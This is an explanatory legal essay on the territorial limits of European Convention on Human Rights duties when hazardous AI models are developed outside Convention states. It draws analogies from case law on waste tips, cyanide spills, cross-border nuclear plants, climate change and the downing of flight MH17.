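# Territorial limits of European human rights duties when hazardous AI is built in another country

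## What is the duty to regulate dangerous activities, and why does the developer's location matter?

The European Convention on Human Rights (the Convention) is a treaty in which European states promise to protect certain basic rights, including the right to life. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg (the Court) applies it, mostly by ruling on individuals' complaints against states. Someone harmed by an AI company cannot sue the company in Strasbourg, and has to show that a state failed to protect them.

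The Convention requires states to control private activities that could kill people. The Court developed this duty in cases about waste tips, mines and factories on the defendant state's own soil. But a company can build an AI model in one country, and people can die from its misuse in another. Anyone assessing what a state should have done about a dangerous model must therefore first determine which state, if any, owed the victim a duty.

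### Which states the Convention binds

The Convention is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. All 46 Council members are parties to it, including every EU state and several countries outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland, Turkey and Ukraine. The United States and China are not parties.

Russia was the forty-seventh member state until the Council of Europe expelled it in March 2022. It stopped being a party to the Convention on 16 September 2022, according to the Council of Europe's *Russia ceases to be party to the European Convention on Human Rights* (2022). The Court can still rule on what Russia did up to that date, when 17,450 applications against it were pending. The membership has not changed since, and the total is again given as 46 in a Council of Europe notice (2026) about a meeting in Monaco.

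### What the duty requires

Much of the Convention prohibits states from doing things, such as torturing people or locking them up without a legal basis. It also creates *positive obligations*, which are duties to act to protect a right. A state can have such a duty even when the threat comes from a private company outside its direct control. The Council of Europe's *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter* makes this point about AI specifically.

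Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life, and the European Court of Human Rights has drawn two positive obligations from it. The state must have a framework of rules, and its authorities must step in when they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to someone's life. Both obligations apply to any activity, public or private, that may endanger life. The Court's *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), a summary by its staff that does not bind the judges, lists cases about hospitals, trains, a construction site, a playground and deep-sea diving.

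The dangerous-activities duty requires states to regulate industrial activities that are dangerous by nature. Its leading case is *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), which arose from a rubbish tip. The Court has held that the rules must suit the special features of the activity, above all the level of risk to life, and must cover its "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision". They must also compel everyone concerned to take practical steps to protect the people at risk. The public has a right to information about the danger, and there must be procedures for finding shortcomings and identifying who made which mistake.

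For an AI company, the list might mean a permit before it trains or releases a very capable model, protection against theft of the model, and inspectors with real access. These are guesses, because the Court leaves the choice of means largely to the state and allows it wide latitude in difficult technical fields. The state doesn't have to guarantee safety, but it must reduce the risk to a reasonable minimum. The Court will not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on it. If people die anyway, the state has breached the duty only if its rules or its control were inadequate, not merely because one person was negligent or a series of unlucky events occurred.

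Two further limits look especially important for AI. First, what the Court expects of a state depends partly on where the threat comes from and how far anyone can mitigate it, so it may well expect less when the danger starts in another country's data centre. Second, people may complain before any harm has happened, but in climate cases the Court has required a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat to the particular applicant's life, reasonably close in time. A general fear of what AI might do one day would be unlikely to meet that test.

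The European Court of Human Rights has not yet applied the dangerous-activities duty to AI. Arnfinn Bårdsen, one of its judges, wrote in Verfassungsblog's *AI and Human Rights at the European Court of Human Rights* (2025) that none of the Court's key judgments on digital technology concerned AI as such. He expects the case law to develop step by step, after states have made and applied their own rules. The three latest right-to-life rulings on the Court's *Article 2* page, from October and November 2026, concern an acid attack on an activist, a suicide at an airport and a police shooting, none of which involves AI.

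The right to life has not been prominent in the European Court of Human Rights' preparation for AI cases. The Court's *Background paper for the Judicial Seminar 2025* (2024) is about AI, and its chapters on case law deal with freedom of expression, fair trials and discrimination. It opens with a quotation from *S. and Marper v the United Kingdom* (2008), where the Court said that a state "claiming a pioneer role in the development of new technologies" has a special responsibility to strike the right balance. This is thin support for a duty to regulate companies, because the case was about the state's own use of technology, in which police kept fingerprints and DNA.

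### Jurisdiction as a threshold

Under Article 1 of the Convention, states "shall secure to everyone within their jurisdiction the rights and freedoms" that the treaty defines. "Jurisdiction" here means a link between a state and a person, and without that link the state owes the person nothing under the Convention. This meaning is narrower than the one lawyers often use, which is a state's power to make and enforce laws.

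The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 1 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) describes jurisdiction as a threshold criterion. The Court must settle it before assessing whether the state did anything wrong, and can raise the issue even if the government has not. If a case fails on jurisdiction, the Court does not consider whether the state's AI rules were adequate.

An early draft of the European Convention on Human Rights would have protected "everyone residing in their territories". A committee of government experts changed this to everyone "within their jurisdiction", a phrase that also appeared in a draft United Nations covenant. The committee thought "residing" might be too restrictive and wanted to cover everybody on a state's territory, including people who did not legally reside there. The Consultative Assembly, the Council of Europe's parliamentary body,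 adopted the text on 25 August 1950 without further discussion of the phrase.

The experts were thinking about visitors and other non-residents, and still in terms of territory. The record does not support reading the change as a decision to extend the Convention beyond national borders. But the words they chose are broader than the problem required, and they left room for exceptions that would have been much harder to defend if the text had referred only to territory.

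The Court still reads Article 1 this way. Jurisdiction is primarily territorial, so the facts behind a complaint must in principle have taken place on the defendant state's territory. Each exception needs special justification, and the main ones apply where a state controls an area abroad or where its agents have a person in their power.

The scale of the harm is not among the exceptions. In *Abdul Wahab Khan v the United Kingdom* (2014), the Court held that jurisdiction does not depend on how serious the alleged breach is. It also saw no reason in principle to distinguish between a person who had left the country voluntarily and one who had never been there. On this reasoning, the very large numbers of deaths that people who worry about advanced AI often have in mind would not by themselves bring the victims within the reach of the Convention.

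### Jurisdiction, the power to regulate, and responsibility

Article 1 jurisdiction, the power to regulate and responsibility are easily confused. Jurisdiction is the link between the state and the person. The power to regulate is the state's legal and practical ability to make rules for a company and enforce them. Responsibility means that the state has breached the Convention, which the Court normally decides after it has established jurisdiction and examined the facts.

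Suppose criminals use a Californian company's model to disable the computers of a hospital in Lyon, and a patient dies. She was in France, so France had jurisdiction over her. The United States has most of the power to regulate the company, but it owes her nothing under the Convention. France probably did not breach its own duties to her if it had adequate rules on hospital security, enforced them, and could have done nothing more about the model.

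The Court considered a similar cross-border split in *Petrović and Others v Croatia* (2025), a case unrelated to AI. Three mothers suspected that their newborn babies had not died in Croatian hospitals, as the hospitals had told them, but had been taken for illegal adoption. Two of the babies had been transferred to a hospital in Serbia, and Croatia argued that Serbia should explain what had happened there. The Court found that it could still examine how far Croatia, within the limits of its own territorial sovereignty, might have taken steps to find out. The fact that some of the events took place in Serbia affected how much the Court could require of Croatia, but did not release Croatia from its duty altogether.

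### Where the person is and where the developer is

The table sets out the possible arrangements, using the ordinary territorial rule and leaving the exceptions aside.

| Person at risk | Developer | Convention state with jurisdiction over the person | State with most power over the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | Paris | France | France |
| Lyon | California | France | United States |
| Warsaw | Paris | Poland | France |
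| São Paulo | Paris | None | France |
| São Paulo | California | None | United States |

The first row describes the old waste-tip situation, where everything is in one country. In the last row, the person and the developer are both outside every Convention state, and the Convention gives the person no protection unless a Convention state involves itself in an unusual way.

People confuse the row pairing Lyon with California and the row pairing São Paulo with Paris. Both involve France, a border and an AI company, so people easily talk about "France's duty to regulate AI" as if it were the same duty in each. The patient in Lyon is within France's jurisdiction, but France lacks control over the company. In the São Paulo case, France controls the company but ordinarily has no jurisdiction over the person affected, so an argument that works for one case may be useless for the other.

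Two decisions from 1983 show how strictly the territorial rule can apply to a failure to act. A woman living in Northern Ireland brought complaints against the United Kingdom and Ireland after her husband was murdered in the Republic of Ireland and her brother in Northern Ireland. She complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened cases before they reached the Court. She argued, among other things, that the United Kingdom had not done all it could to combat IRA terrorism. The Commission held that the United Kingdom had jurisdiction only in respect of the brother, and Ireland only in respect of the husband, because of where each man was when he died.

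If that is right, a state does not owe Convention duties to people in a neighbouring country merely because it fails to restrain a dangerous group or company at home that endangers them. The Court has since taken a similarly territorial approach to greenhouse gas emissions in *Duarte Agostinho and Others v Portugal and 32 others* (2024). But the 1983 decisions leave open whether a state owes such duties when its own actions contribute to the harm. The Commission also considered whether any action by the British authorities could have played a part in the husband's death, and noted that the woman had never alleged one. A government that had licensed or subsidised an AI developer would have acted, and a lawyer for a victim abroad would certainly point this out.

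### Three kinds of model, and where the developers are

How much a state can do about a foreign developer also depends on whether and how the model reaches people. A *hosted model* runs on its provider's servers, and people use it over the internet. An *internal model* is one that its developer uses but does not offer to the public. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are free for anyone to download, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter it.

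A provider can switch off a hosted model, which gives the provider's home country very direct power over it. Digital Watch's *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* describes how Anthropic, an American developer, shut off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 only days after launching them, following a US government directive under its export controls. A European government can ban a foreign service from its own market, but it has no comparable power over servers and staff in another country. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, even the home country cannot recall the copies.

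Most of the leading developers are outside the Convention states. Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google and Meta have theirs just to the south. China is the other main centre, with Alibaba and DeepSeek in Hangzhou and Moonshot AI in Beijing, and Chinese companies have released many of their models as open weights. For most people in Europe, then, the Lyon example is the relevant case. But Mistral AI is based in Paris, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London although its parent company is Californian, so France and the United Kingdom also have to consider what they owe to people abroad.

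## How does an AI developer abroad differ from a dangerous plant at home or just across a border?

The European Court of Human Rights' leading case on the dangerous-activities duty, *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), concerns a rubbish tip on a hillside in Istanbul. The city began dumping household rubbish there in the early 1970s, when the nearest built-up area was about 3.5 kilometres away. People then built unauthorised houses closer and closer to the tip, until some stood fifty metres from the waste. On 28 April 1993 methane exploded inside the tip, the slope gave way and the rubbish buried about ten homes. Thirty-nine people died, including nine close relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız, who brought the case.

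The authorities had known of the danger for almost two years. On 7 May 1991 a committee of experts, working for a local court, reported that the tip had no system for collecting gas and no means of preventing an explosion. The prime minister's environment office urged the city and the district to fix this. Istanbul City Council opposed the recommendation, and later opposed the district mayor's request that a court close the tip. The Court found two violations of the right to life, one because Turkey had not prevented the deaths and one because its criminal courts had not dealt with them adequately.

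### What Turkey could have done about the tip

On paper, Turkey already had most of the rules that the Court requires for a dangerous activity. Turkey could apply them because the tip was on its territory.

City councils issued permits for waste sites. An operator needs land to run such a site, so the authorities could stop it by keeping it off the land. A Californian company needs no land, permit or anything similar from France or Poland to train a model. It may want customers in those countries later, but the model will already exist by then.

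Regulations of March 1991 prohibited new rubbish tips within 1,000 metres of housing, and new housing around existing tips. Such distance protects people from exploding gas, but it does not protect a hospital patient in Lyon from criminals using an AI model that runs on servers 9,000 kilometres away. When an AI developer is abroad, a government suffers the main drawback of distance, loss of control, without its people being any safer.

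The same regulations required pipes to drain off the gas. The Court thought installing them in time could have been effective without diverting excessive resources. The city ran the site, so it could have sent in contractors. A European government that wants a hosted model to refuse dangerous requests has to get the developer to change the model.

The regulations required the tip to have a fence for security, and it had none. One of the main security worries with an AI model is that somebody will steal its parameters, and the safeguards that matter against this are in the developer's own buildings and computer systems.

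Inspection was also easy. The 1991 experts, a professor of environmental engineering, a land registry official and a forensic doctor, reported thirteen days after the court set up their committee. Outsiders can test a hosted AI model by asking it questions, but they learn much less than people who can examine its parameters, training records and logs. They can't test an internal model at all unless the developer gives them access.

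The Turkish government could not show that it had told the residents anything about the risk. The Court added that even a proper warning would not have excused it without more practical measures. The authorities could easily have given a warning, because they had the experts' report and knew who lived beside the tip, since they were charging those people council tax. But a government that wants to warn its residents about a foreign model may have little information beyond what the developer publishes, and it may not know which of them are in danger.

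The inquiry after the explosion began well. Police and a crisis unit reached the site the same day, and the public prosecutor arrived two days later with three professors of civil engineering. In less than three weeks, the professors assigned a quarter of the blame each to the city council, the district council and the slum's inhabitants, and an eighth each to the environment ministry and the government. The proceedings failed at the trial, where the two mayors received suspended fines worth about 9.70 euros for neglecting their duties, and the judges left open whether anyone was responsible for the deaths.

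A French prosecutor could move just as fast at the hospital in Lyon, but she would need help from the company or the American authorities to get the developer's logs. The European Court of Human Rights requires a thorough official inquiry partly because, in its view, public authorities are often the only ones who know enough to work out what caused such an accident. With a foreign AI model, the developer is likely to have most of that knowledge.

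Turkey's defence was also weaker than a European government's would be in a case about a foreign model. The Turkish authorities had set up the tip themselves and authorised its operation, and the Court counted this against them. The Court also stressed that the measures they should have taken "fall precisely within the powers conferred on the authorities". A European state has no such powers over a laboratory in California, so by that standard it can hardly be at fault for failing to inspect one.

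### When the danger crosses a border

Foreign ownership does not by itself put a plant beyond a state's control. In the European Court of Human Rights case *Tătar c. Roumanie* (2009), the danger came from a gold-extraction plant at Baia Mare in Romania. Esmeralda Exploration, an Australian company, co-owned the plant's operator with a Romanian state enterprise and three other Romanian companies. The plant's sodium cyanide process was new to Romania, though Esmeralda had used it on other continents. Romania could still regulate the plant. The operator needed permission from the labour and health ministries to use cyanide, and it could not officially start until it had an environmental permit, which it obtained on 21 December 1999.

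Forty days later, on 30 January 2000, nearly 100,000 cubic metres of polluted water escaped into local rivers. It flowed into Hungary, through Serbia and Montenegro, back into Romania and down the Danube to the Black Sea, covering 800 kilometres in two weeks. About 1,240 tonnes of fish died in Hungary alone. A task force working for the EU found no direct evidence of harm to people's health.

Vasile Tătar and his son Paul, who lived 100 metres from the plant, brought the complaint. The European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had violated Article 8, which protects private life and the home, rather than the right to life. Romania had not properly assessed the risks before it let the plant open. It had kept a 1993 environmental study from the public, and after the spill it did not tell residents what the consequences might be or how it would prevent another spill.

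Part of this reasoning could help people who want states to regulate AI. The Court noted that the technology was new to the country and that nobody knew how it would affect the environment there. It cited the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying effective and proportionate measures against serious and irreversible damage. A government would find it hard to defend a lack of AI rules just by saying that experts disagree about the risks. But Romania also had a specific study warning of the danger, and the plant was on its own soil.

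The Court said very little about the spill's effects abroad. It recalled, "in the spirit" of declarations from the United Nations environmental conferences in Stockholm (1972) and Rio (1992), that authorities have a general duty to discourage and prevent the transfer to other states of substances that seriously damage the environment. No Hungarian was a party to the case, and the declarations are not binding treaties. The remark therefore does not establish that Romania owed Convention duties to people in Hungary, and a lawyer for the patient in São Paulo would be unwise to rely heavily on it. International law's general rule against causing serious harm to other countries is a separate matter for the Hungarian state to raise.

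### Notice and objection

Two treaties from the early 1990s give the neighbours of dangerous plants a right to information about them. One, the Convention on the Transboundary Effects of Industrial Accidents, requires states to identify sites that hold large quantities of hazardous substances, notify any neighbour an accident could affect, and prepare for emergencies. It came into force in April 2000, less than three months after the Baia Mare cyanide spill in Romania. Other treaties already bound Romania at the time, and *Přeshraniční znečištění v případu úniku kyanidu z těžebního provozu v Baia Mare* (Hlušičková and Vícha, 2023) analyses the resulting obligations.

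The Espoo Convention, adopted in 1991, applies earlier, when a project is still a plan. A state that wants to build something on the treaty's list, such as a refinery, a nuclear reactor or a large dam, must notify any neighbour likely to suffer significant environmental harm. It must also share its assessment, consult the neighbour, let the public there comment, and take the results into account, after which it may go ahead.

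Lithuania has spent years finding out how much these rights help in practice. Belarus built its first nuclear power plant at Astravets (also spelled Ostrovets), close to the Lithuanian border and the capital, Vilnius. Belarus is not a Convention state, so the situation resembles that of Lyon and California. A Vilnius resident who fears the reactors can complain in Strasbourg only about Lithuania.

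Lithuania has taken part in the cross-border assessment of Belarus's nuclear plant since 2008, according to 15min's *Espoo committee*, a Lithuanian news report. The committee that monitors the Espoo Convention found that Belarus chose the site before informing Lithuania, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Espoo Convention’s Implementation Committee finds that Belarus breached the international convention*. The convention's member states agreed in June 2014 that Belarus was in breach. They also asked it to invite an independent assessment by the International Atomic Energy Agency, writes Mitev (2014) in *Belarus Nuclear Plant In Non-Compliance With Espoo Convention*.

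In February 2019 the parties to the Espoo Convention held that Belarus had not given enough information to justify its choice of site for a nuclear plant. The Belarusian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2019) objected that the convention contains no criterion of sufficiency and that the convention's committee had never explained what was missing. The finding concerned Belarus's documentation and did not establish that the reactors were unsafe. The plant began generating electricity in November 2020. In December 2023 the parties unanimously reaffirmed the violations and noted insufficient progress, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of the Environment's *Parties to the Espoo Convention have unanimously reaffirmed Belarus's violations* (2023).

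In the Council of the European Union's *Environmental and safety implications of the Belarusian Nuclear Power Plant in Ostrovets* (2026), Lithuania told the other EU governments that its nuclear regulator had sent Belarus questions in May 2025 and had received no reply to many of its technical requests. Belarusian officials were talking about a third reactor. At the end of 2025 Belarus did notify Lithuania of a planned radioactive waste store, with three possible locations, and Lithuania sent 27 comments. By then the press had reported that Belarus seemed to prefer the location nearest Vilnius and had begun work there.

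This is little to show for almost two decades of effort, but a government worried about a foreign AI model gets even less. The Espoo list does not include training an AI model. A large gas-fired power station built to supply a data centre could be on it, but neighbouring countries would then be notified about the station's pollution, not the model. The Industrial Accidents Convention depends on quantities of hazardous substances, and model weights aren't a hazardous substance. In any case, the United States signed the Espoo Convention without ratifying it, and China is not a party. No comparable treaty requires either country to tell European governments that a company is about to train a dangerous model or is already running one internally.

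### Suing the operator

Austria has no nuclear power stations in operation, but the Czech plant at Temelín is 50 kilometres from its border. The province of Upper Austria owns farmland and an agricultural college about 60 kilometres from the reactors. In 2001 the province and some private landowners sued the plant's operator, ČEZ, in a court in Linz, Austria. They asked for an order to end the actual or potential nuisance from radiation, which could have meant modifying the plant or shutting it down.

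Austrian law normally lets a landowner demand an end to a serious nuisance from neighbouring land. If the source is an officially authorised installation, though, the landowner can only claim compensation for damage. The Austrian Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that this exception covered only installations with an Austrian authorisation, since it saw no reason to restrict Austrian landowners' rights for the benefit of a foreign economy. A Czech plant with a Czech permit could therefore face an injunction, unlike an authorised Austrian plant.

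The European Court of Justice rejected this in *Land Oberösterreich v ČEZ as* (2009), holding that Austria was in effect discriminating by nationality. The court found that protecting life and health could not justify the difference, because the Czech permit was itself part of a European system for protecting people from radiation. EU law set basic safety standards, and the European Commission had carried out checks at Temelín in 2004 and 2005. If Austria thought the system was failing, it could ask for stricter standards or bring a case against the Czech Republic. The judges also cited the preamble to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which places responsibility for nuclear safety on the state with jurisdiction over the installation.

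Austria may have gained more by negotiating. It reached an agreement with the Czech government at Melk in December 2000 and agreed on further commitments in November 2001, while the Czech Republic was preparing to join the EU. The EU was then examining reactors in all the candidate countries, recommending improvements and monitoring whether the candidates made them. It had no such influence over Belarus. The European Commission "cannot decide what's happening on the territory of Belarus", said Rebecca Harms, a German member of the European Parliament, in The Lithuania Tribune's *Lithuania’s law to help draw Brussels’ attention to Belarus’ N-plant problem*.

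The Temelín judgment is less of an obstacle to a lawsuit against a Californian AI developer than it may seem. The European Court of Justice relied on a system of standards and checks that both countries shared, and no such system connects Austria with California. An American permit, if one existed, would not have to receive the same respect. (A developer in Paris might have a better argument, since the EU's AI Act applies to it as well as to Austrian companies.)

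Enforcement would be the harder problem. The court in Linz had assumed that other EU states would have to enforce its injunction, but the European Court of Justice did not need to decide that point. American courts have no duty under EU law to enforce an Austrian order. In practice, such an order would mainly affect what the company owned or sold in Europe, and it might have very little effect on a model used only inside the company.

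### Refusing the product and preparing for the worst

Lithuania could not close the Astravets plant, but on 20 April 2017 its parliament passed a law against buying the plant's electricity, by 87 votes to none with one abstention. The law concerns unsafe nuclear plants in non-EU countries within 100 kilometres of the Lithuanian border, according to FAOLEX's *Law No. XIII-306* (2017), an entry in the United Nations food agency's database of legislation. Belsat, a Warsaw-based broadcaster, reported an exception for electricity that Lithuania needs to keep its own energy system working. A second law, dated 15 June 2017, declared the Astravets plant a threat to national security, the environment and public health, according to FAOLEX's *Law No. XIII-451* (2017).

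The law was partly meant to make the plant a bad investment. In *Linas Linkevičius* (Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2017), the foreign minister argued that the law and the attitude of other countries in the region undermined the project's economic feasibility. Lithuania's parliament also asked neighbouring states to refuse the electricity (L24, *The Seimas calls on the neighbouring states to deny access to electricity*), but Belarus still finished the plant.

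A boycott of this kind puts pressure on the operator but does little else for safety. If a reactor at Astravets melts down, Vilnius will be in the same danger whether or not Lithuania was buying the power. Refusing a hosted AI model can do more, because the service itself may cause the harm. If a chatbot is giving people in Lithuania instructions for making poison, blocking it there removes at least the easiest way to get them. But the block does not stop a criminal in a third country from using the model to attack a Lithuanian hospital, just as the boycott does not protect Vilnius from a meltdown.

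Preparation depends least on anyone else's cooperation. Lithuania has rehearsed for an accident at Astravets and given nearby residents iodine tablets, which help protect the thyroid from radioactive iodine. It knew what to stock and where to hand it out because the plant's location is known and physicists understand what a damaged reactor releases. Planning for the misuse of an AI model involves much more guesswork. Even so, hospitals that can keep working without their computers and laboratories that can detect a new disease quickly are useful whether or not AI caused the emergency. They are also within a European state's own powers, as the gas pipes were within Istanbul's, so a state that had neglected them could not easily defend itself by saying that the developer was American.

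### The comparison, element by element

| Element | Plant at home | Plant across the border | AI developer abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | The state grants or refuses it | The neighbour decides, sometimes after consultation | The home country decides, if it requires one |
| Siting | The state can keep the plant away from homes | The threatened state can comment on the site | Distance gives little or no protection |
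| Operation | The state can order safety equipment | The neighbour decides, within any shared standards | The developer decides, within the home country's rules |
| Security | The state can require a fence or guards | The neighbour's task | Theft of the model is for the developer and home country to prevent |
| Inspection | Inspectors can enter | The neighbour's inspectors, or international ones by agreement | Outside tests of a hosted model; otherwise by agreement |
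| Public information | The state can obtain it and pass it on | Treaties may require the neighbour to share it | Mostly what the developer or home country discloses |
| Inquiry after deaths | Police can reach the site, files and witnesses | Police can examine the damage, but need help at the source | Police can examine the damage, but need help with the developer's records |
| Refusing the product | Rarely needed, since the state can close the plant | Cuts the plant's income, not the danger | Can block some routes to harm |
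| Emergency preparation | Possible, for a known site and hazard | Possible, for a known site and hazard | Possible, but the hazard is harder to predict |

AI is less elusive than the right-hand column makes it look. Training the most capable models takes buildings full of specialised chips that use as much electricity as a town. These sites are fixed and hard to hide, and the home country can license them, inspect them or cut their power. Foreign developers also use data centres in Europe, which European inspectors can visit. But inspectors may be able to achieve less there than at an industrial plant. The company at Baia Mare could not move its ponds of cyanide, whereas an AI developer can copy a model to another country and keep serving customers from there. Closing one data centre would therefore not necessarily remove the danger, while draining the gas at Istanbul would have done so.

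Governments can also identify the developers more easily than they often can cybercriminals, because so few companies build the leading models. Knowing whom to ask does not guarantee an answer, and many of Lithuania's questions to Belarus about the Astravets nuclear plant are still unanswered. But the large American developers have offices, staff and paying customers in Europe, so they have much more to lose by ignoring a European regulator than Belarus had.

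## Must a state protect its residents from an AI model built abroad?

A state must protect its residents from an AI model built abroad, but only as far as it reasonably can. If a model built in California helps to kill a patient in Lyon, France cannot end the case by pointing out that the model is American, because the patient was on French soil and France owed her the protection of the European Convention on Human Rights. The dispute will be about what France knew, what it could have done, and whether that would have helped her.

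The European Court of Human Rights has not yet applied the dangerous-activities duty to AI, so the answer has to be drawn by analogy from other cases. The most useful ones are about climate change, a separatist prison, missing babies and a missile attack on an airliner, though none fits exactly.

### The patient is within France's jurisdiction

The closest case is *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024). An association of older Swiss women and four of its members complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. Part of their complaint concerned "embedded emissions", the greenhouse gases that foreign producers release in making goods for Swiss consumers. By one estimate, these made up 70% of the country's greenhouse gas footprint in 2015.

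The Swiss government accepted that it had jurisdiction over the women for emissions inside Switzerland, but not for emissions abroad. It argued that its authorities had no direct control over foreign factories, and that under the Court's case law a state does not acquire jurisdiction just because it is able to act. It added that the climate treaties make each state responsible for emissions on its own territory. A government defending itself in an AI case would probably argue much the same about a foreign laboratory.

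The Court dismissed the objection, finding "no genuine issue of jurisdiction". All the applicants lived in Switzerland, so Switzerland had to answer for any violation of their rights attributable to it. They had not asked it to act abroad or to protect anyone there. The Court treated Switzerland's responsibility for the effects of imported emissions as a separate question for the merits.

The same reasoning applies to an AI model. The patient in Lyon is within France's jurisdiction wherever the developer's servers are.

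"Residents" is not quite the right word. In a 2012 case about people removed from the Chagos Islands, the European Court of Human Rights held that living in a Convention state is not enough by itself to bring someone within that state's jurisdiction, because jurisdiction depends on the subject of the complaint. A Brazilian tourist who dies in a Lyon hospital is therefore within France's jurisdiction, while a Lyon resident who dies in a São Paulo hospital ordinarily is not.

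The European Commission of Human Rights followed the same logic in its 1983 decisions about the two murders in Ireland, looking at the situation of the murdered men rather than that of the woman who complained. On this approach, the United Kingdom would have owed protection to the brother, who died in Northern Ireland, even if his killers had come from across the border.

In *W. v. the United Kingdom* (1983), the complaint about the brother met the European Commission of Human Rights' test for jurisdiction but still failed. The Commission did not think it was its job to examine in detail how suitable and effective the British measures against terrorism were. A family in Lyon could easily win on jurisdiction and still lose in the same way.

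### When the danger is outside the state's control

In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Ilaşcu and Others v. Moldova and Russia* on the treatment of four men whom Russian-backed separatists had imprisoned in Transdniestria, a region of Moldova that the government had lost in a civil war. The Court accepted that Moldova had no control there but held that the prisoners were still within Moldova's jurisdiction. Moldova had to take "the diplomatic, economic, judicial or other measures" that were in its power and that international law allowed, including whatever legal and diplomatic steps it could take with foreign states and international organisations.

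The judges then asked whether a minimum effort had been possible and whether Moldova should have made it, though they left the choice of measures to Moldova. Until May 2001 Moldova's record was reasonable. Its supreme court had quashed the men's convictions, doctors had gone to examine them, and officials had raised their release with both the separatists and Russia. The separatists released Ilie Ilaşcu that month but kept the other three men. After that, Moldova seems only to have mentioned them orally in its talks with the separatists, and the Court had no evidence that it had approached Russia about them. The Court found that Moldova had not met its positive obligations in this later period.

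This standard is low. It did not require Moldova to defeat forces backed by Russia, yet Moldova still failed to meet it after May 2001. A European government might fail in the same way if it knew that a foreign AI model was endangering its hospitals and never contacted the developer or the developer's home government.

Transdniestria, however, was Moldova's own territory, whereas France has no claim to govern California. France's lawyers would argue that the duty to use diplomacy only makes up for a state's lost control over part of its own land. That is a good argument against any duty to get results in Washington, but it is less convincing against a duty to ask, since France has far more control over a hospital in Lyon than Moldova had over the prison.

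The missing babies case supports a duty to act at home even when much of the story lies abroad. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Petrović and Others v. Croatia* (2025), the Court would not let Croatia leave it to Serbia to account for the two babies taken there, since each state answers for its own share when several may be at fault. It found that Croatia had violated the mothers' right to respect for private and family life. (The right to life was not at issue.)

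Croatia could have checked what happened to the babies before they left, whether they had really gone to Serbia for treatment, and whether anyone in Croatia was involved in taking them. It could also have asked Serbia for help under treaties between the two countries. Instead, Croatian prosecutors rejected the mothers' complaints because the time limit for prosecution had expired. The Court gave Croatia a year to set up a procedure that could give parents credible answers.

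The Court did not decide whether Croatia had to demand more from Serbia, because the mothers could use a procedure that Serbia had created in 2020, go to Serbian prosecutors or bring their own case against Serbia in Strasbourg. A family in Lyon might be able to sue the developer in California, but it cannot bring a case against the United States in Strasbourg. The Court's reason for leaving that question open is therefore weaker when the developer's home country is outside the Convention. The Court may one day have to decide how hard a state must press such a country for help.

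### Flight MH17 and the problem of hindsight

On 17 July 2014 a missile supplied by Russia hit Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Relatives of three of them complained that Ukraine should have completely closed the airspace above the conflict.

Ukraine had already closed the airspace below 26,000 feet to civilian aircraft in June, because it believed the separatists had only shoulder-fired missiles with a range of about 15,000 feet. On 14 July someone shot down a Ukrainian military aircraft at about 21,300 feet, and Ukraine raised the limit to 32,000 feet. Two days later it lost a fighter at about 27,000 feet. MH17 was flying at 33,000 feet, just above the closed zone. The launcher used to shoot it down had arrived from Russia only the night before.

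In January 2026 the European Court of Human Rights rejected the complaint in *Ioppa and Others v. Ukraine* (2026) because the relatives had not first taken it to the Ukrainian authorities. The court did not decide whether Ukraine should have closed the airspace. It also did not say that the weapon's foreign origin released Ukraine from its duty, but this is only weak evidence that the duty still applied, because the court rejected the complaint on procedural grounds and did not need to settle the point.

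The decision is more helpful on what a state ought to have known. The Court wanted a national inquiry to establish what officials should have concluded from the attacks of 14 and 16 July, and it refused to speculate about whether they should have known of the launcher. Even specialists read the evidence differently. In 2015 the Dutch Safety Board concluded that both aircraft had been flying too high for shoulder-fired missiles, so the attackers must have had a weapon that could reach an airliner. Dutch military intelligence had thought that a shoulder-fired missile might have hit the first aircraft.

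An AI case could easily raise the same difficulty. After a cyberattack, investigators may not know at first whether the attackers used an AI model, let alone which one. Even if they eventually find out, that does not show that the government should have known before the attack.

A family in Lyon would also have to try French remedies first. In *Ioppa*, the German relatives assumed that Ukrainian remedies were closed to foreigners, but the Court found that Ukrainian law allowed foreigners to use them. Doubts about whether a remedy will succeed do not justify skipping it unless it is obviously futile.

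### Knowledge, reasonable measures and causation

The rule that the authorities must act when they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to life comes from *Osman v the United Kingdom* (1998). A London teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, shot him and killed his father. The family said the police had missed clear warnings. As the European Court of Human Rights restated the test in the MH17 case, a breach requires that the risk was to an identified individual and that the authorities failed to take measures within their powers that might reasonably have been expected to avoid it. The Osmans lost because the Court was not persuaded that the police ever knew, or ought to have known, of such a risk.

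The dangerous-activities duty doesn't require officials to know who will be harmed, and they will rarely know which patient a cyberattack will kill. Turkey was at fault for the deaths of thirty-nine people at a rubbish tip in Istanbul because it knew about the methane, whether or not it knew who would die. The Swiss women argued similarly that the immediacy of a risk matters when the police must protect a particular person, but not when a state must pass adequate laws.

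National judges have not always drawn this line. Norway's Supreme Court applied the "real and immediate" wording to ten licences for oil exploration and production in the Barents Sea. As the European Court of Human Rights recounts in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Norwegian court found no such risk to life because it was uncertain whether, or how much, the licences would lead to emissions, and any effect on the climate was far off. A government could make the same argument about an AI model that has not yet hurt anyone, but hardly about a kind of attack that has already shut two of its hospitals.

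A victim must also connect the state's failure to the harm by showing that reasonable measures could have had a "real prospect" of changing the outcome or reducing the harm. She does not have to prove that they would have prevented it. The Court used this test in *O'Keeffe v Ireland* (2014), about sexual abuse in a primary school, and again in *KlimaSeniorinnen*.

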